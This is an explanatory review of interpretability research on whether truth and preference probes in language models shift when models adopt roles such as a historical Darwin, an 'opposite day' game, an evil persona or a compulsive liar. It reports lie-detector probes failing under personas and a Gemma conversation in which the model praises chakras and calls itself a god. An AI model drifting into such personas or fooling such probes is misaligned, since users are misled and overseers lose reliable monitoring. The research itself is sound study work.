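At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 with a role prompt, 0.93 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.56 after character training. These figures use the original probe's raw units, so they can't be compared with the calibrated shifts above. Character training produced the smallest gap even though it made the model most committed to the beliefs, so the gap is a poor measure of how deeply a model has adopted a worldview.

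A gap can be large without any falsehood moving towards "true". The table shows the changes at layer 30, also in raw units.

| Statements | Role prompt | 32 examples | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple truths | −2.38 | −3.26 | −2.55 |
| Truths the person accepted | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Believed falsehoods | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Rejected falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |

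Every score fell, including those for simple truths. Scores for believed falsehoods fell by less than those for rejected ones, so the gap with the role prompt is −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. The role limited the decline for believed falsehoods, but neither kind of falsehood came to look true.

The same table contains some evidence that the role affected how the model represents truth. Under the prompt, scores for truths the person accepted fell 0.70 more than scores for falsehoods the person believed, so the gap between them shrank. But layer 30 is a poor place to measure this, because the probe could not tell ordinary true and false statements apart at layers 24 to 30 when the researchers put them into Llama's chat format. At layer 56, a true statement scored higher than a false one 92% of the time.

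On Llama, part of the gap also doesn't depend on the particular person. Examples from the persona's own life produced a gap of 0.88, examples from other people's lives produced 0.67, and neutral facts on subjects such as Antarctica produced about 0.33. On Qwen, only examples from the persona's own life produced a positive gap.

### Whether the probe measures plausibility

A statement about the aether sounds more plausible than most of the false statements a probe learns from, so its score may partly reflect plausibility. Llama's believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after ordinary fine-tuning, an increase of only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. A perfect truth probe would have scored them near 0.

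Sturgeon and colleagues reply that the network represents what the person would endorse and what is true along separate directions. They trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods the person would believe from those the person would reject, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003). When the model had no role, the truth probe also gave the two kinds of falsehood similar raw scores (−1.10 and −0.97), far below the 0.41 for truths from the same era.

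This reply rules out that the truth probe simply detects what Darwin would say. It doesn't rule out that the probe responds partly to how likely a statement is to appear in ordinary text, since both kinds of falsehood might be about equally likely to appear there.

Their other argument compares individual claims. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama defended about 27% of the claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation above average and about 7% of those one standard deviation below. A claim's plausibility could raise both its score and the chance that Llama defends it, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the change in each score during training, which the claim's original plausibility should affect less. The relationship remained at layer 30, where they measured it, but it was weak (a correlation of 0.15).

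*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many truth probes fail when a model plays a persona who denies established facts.

### Facts that change sides during a conversation

Much larger changes appear in conversations that draw the model into a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and filled in the model's reply, once with "yes" and once with "no". They trained a probe on the activations at that word to tell right answers from wrong ones.

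When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, their first probe scored wrong answers to other questions as more factual than right ones. The probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The new probe had to label the facts correctly whichever answer the instructions called for.

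They summarised its results with a margin:

margin = Σ (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

The sum over all the questions in a set is positive when the probe separates the answers correctly and negative when their sides are reversed.

The researchers then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras. The chakra result is clearer because, for the consciousness conversation, the researchers counted a denial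 of conscious experience as the correct answer, which is open to dispute.

These changes could reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations switched back and forth as Gemma took each part. They moved partway back after the model criticised its own claims about chakras. They changed much less after Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, even though it was full of false claims.

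Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows or believes. On this reading, the direction labelled "factual" comes to represent what is true for the character the model is playing. The researchers took their main measurements after supplying the answer, so those measurements can't show that the representations cause the answers. They separately altered the activations before an answer, and the effect in the chakra conversation was the opposite of the effect in an empty context.

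### Preferences that follow an evil persona

Preferences behave similarly. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and recorded which one each model chose to do. They used these choices to calculate how strongly the model preferred each of thousands of tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the preference from the activations. The probe's direction resembles the persona vectors that other researchers build for traits such as malice, but it comes from the model's choices instead of examples of a trait.

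The researchers then showed Gemma replies to harmful requests and to harmless ones on the same subjects. For the default assistant, the harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When the prompt gave the model an evil persona, the harmful replies scored 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate network that only represents the text still scored the harmful replies lower, so the words of the conversation probably don't explain the reversal.

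The evil persona seems to use part of the assistant's own scale of good and bad, but with different tasks at the top. A probe trained only on the assistant's choices predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' preferences were negatively correlated (−0.15). Adding the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of another could also make Gemma choose either task under each of six role prompts. It could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the direction does more than make the model obey its role.

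The evidence is weaker outside Gemma. On Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless replies shrank under the evil persona but did not reverse, and the methods that controlled Gemma's choices had no similar effect. A probe trained on Qwen's default assistant also barely predicted the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

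| | Historical beliefs | Facts in conversation | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Mainly Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3.5 122B |
| Probe training | Plain true and false statements | Right and wrong answers, including opposite day | Choices between tasks |
| Place measured | End of a claim in the user's message | "Yes" or "no" in the model's reply | End of the user's message or the model's reply |
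| Source of the role | A prompt, examples or fine-tuning | A conversation about the subject | Usually one prompt |

Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they put the statements in the model's own turn instead of a user's message. This is evidence against placement as an explanation. Placement could have mattered because a model playing Darwin could represent a user's claim as false without contradicting its character.

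Gilg and colleagues also found a reversal in the user's turn. Their preference probe happens to separate true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma. When the prompt described the model as a compulsive liar, the separation changed to −1.84. These user messages asked the model to say the statement, so they differed slightly from the bare claims in the historical study. Placement mattered for harmful tasks, where the clean reversal appeared only in Gemma's reply. Placement can affect the size of a change, but it probably doesn't explain the whole conflict.

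Conversation length explains even less. The liar role took one prompt, opposite day took three short exchanges, and the argument about consciousness switched sides with every message.

The subject of the role-play may matter more than its length. In the chakra conversation, the model had made claims about chakras, and its representations on that subject reversed, while those of general science facts did not. A prompt that describes Darwin's era and manner of speaking doesn't make the model argue for the aether, so the historical falsehoods may be closer to the general questions in the conversation study than to the questions about chakras. Researchers could test this by having a simulated Darwin defend the aether for several turns before applying the probe.

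The probes are another likely cause. A probe trained on plain statements need not depend on whether an answer suits the speaker, because those statements have no speaker. A probe trained on a model's replies may also detect whether a reply is appropriate, and a preference probe is designed to measure approval. Adding examples of opposite day to the training data removes one such confusion, but others could remain.

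Finally, the clearest reversals in both of the other studies come from Gemma, which Sturgeon and colleagues did not test. Lampinen and colleagues also reproduced the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, but it answered their harder questions too poorly to be used in the longer conversations. Applying all three probes to one model, with the same statements and roles, would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

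### Playing a role or realising it

Researchers who agree on the measurements could still disagree about whose beliefs they had measured. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, first circulated in 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* that a system has a quasi-belief if attributing the belief to it helps to explain and predict its behaviour, whether or not it has a real mind.

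Chalmers also distinguishes playing a role from realising it. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't acquire Hamlet's beliefs, but a system that realises a character has the character's quasi-beliefs as its own. In a debate reproduced in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he applies the distinction to Anthropic's chat model: "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant."

Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, questioned the distinction between realising a character and playing one in the same debate. He objected that the same network can continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says when he was born, and it seems odd to say that the network realises Kennedy. Saying that it realises its own conception of Kennedy sounds much like saying that it plays him. The objection fits the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which the assistant is one of many characters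 the network can produce.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared believed and rejected falsehoods partly to test Chalmers's distinction. After ordinary fine-tuning, it is hard to say that the simulated Darwin has a quasi-belief in the aether, because he usually withdraws such claims when challenged and seldom reasons from them. The character-trained Darwin maintains them when challenged and reasons from them much more reliably, so he comes closer to realising the role. Only the character-trained Darwin holds his period's beliefs with much coherence, which Beckmann and Butlin list among Chalmers's criteria for identifying what we are talking to.

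Behaviour may not settle the matter, though. Berger and Dung point out that good role-play resembles the behaviour it imitates, and that theories of role-play often leave unclear which behaviour would count against them. A model that had only become better at acting would also defend the aether more firmly, so evidence from inside the network is useful. On Llama, the character-trained model's truth scores moved in the same direction as its behaviour, but much less.

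Some philosophers would entirely reject the idea that a model realises a role. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats a persona as a fictional character that the model generates. It argues that fictionalists can explain the model's behaviour without assuming it has the character's mental states, whereas realists must also explain how training could give it those states.

### From historical figures to novices

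Having a model simulate historical beliefs is only an indirect test of how well it simulates expertise. Darwin was a leading expert, and his mistakes were often the accepted science of his time. A beginner may have no belief about a subject, or may know a rule and apply it badly. None of the three studies compares a model playing a novice with one playing an expert.

The method would transfer fairly easily. The simulated pupil who adds numerators and denominators separately would answer 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3. Researchers could apply a truth probe to that answer, to an unrelated wrong answer such as 7, and to the correct answer, 5/6, first with the model in an expert role and then in the pupil's.

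If the role changes only what the model says, 5/6 should score highest under both roles. If the model's representation of truth changes with the role, 2/5 should overtake 5/6 under the pupil role, while 7 stays low. A gap between 2/5 and 7 would not be enough to show such a change, because a prompt can produce that gap without making either answer look true. The researchers would also need to repeat the test after the model had written out solutions to several problems as the pupil, since discussing a subject may be what changes how the model represents facts about it.

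A chat model has to work out the sum before it can represent the answer as right or wrong, so the result could differ from the one in the chess model Maia-2, where simple facts about the board remained readable at every rating. A model that never worked out 5/6 in the pupil's role would have no hidden knowledge of the correct answer.
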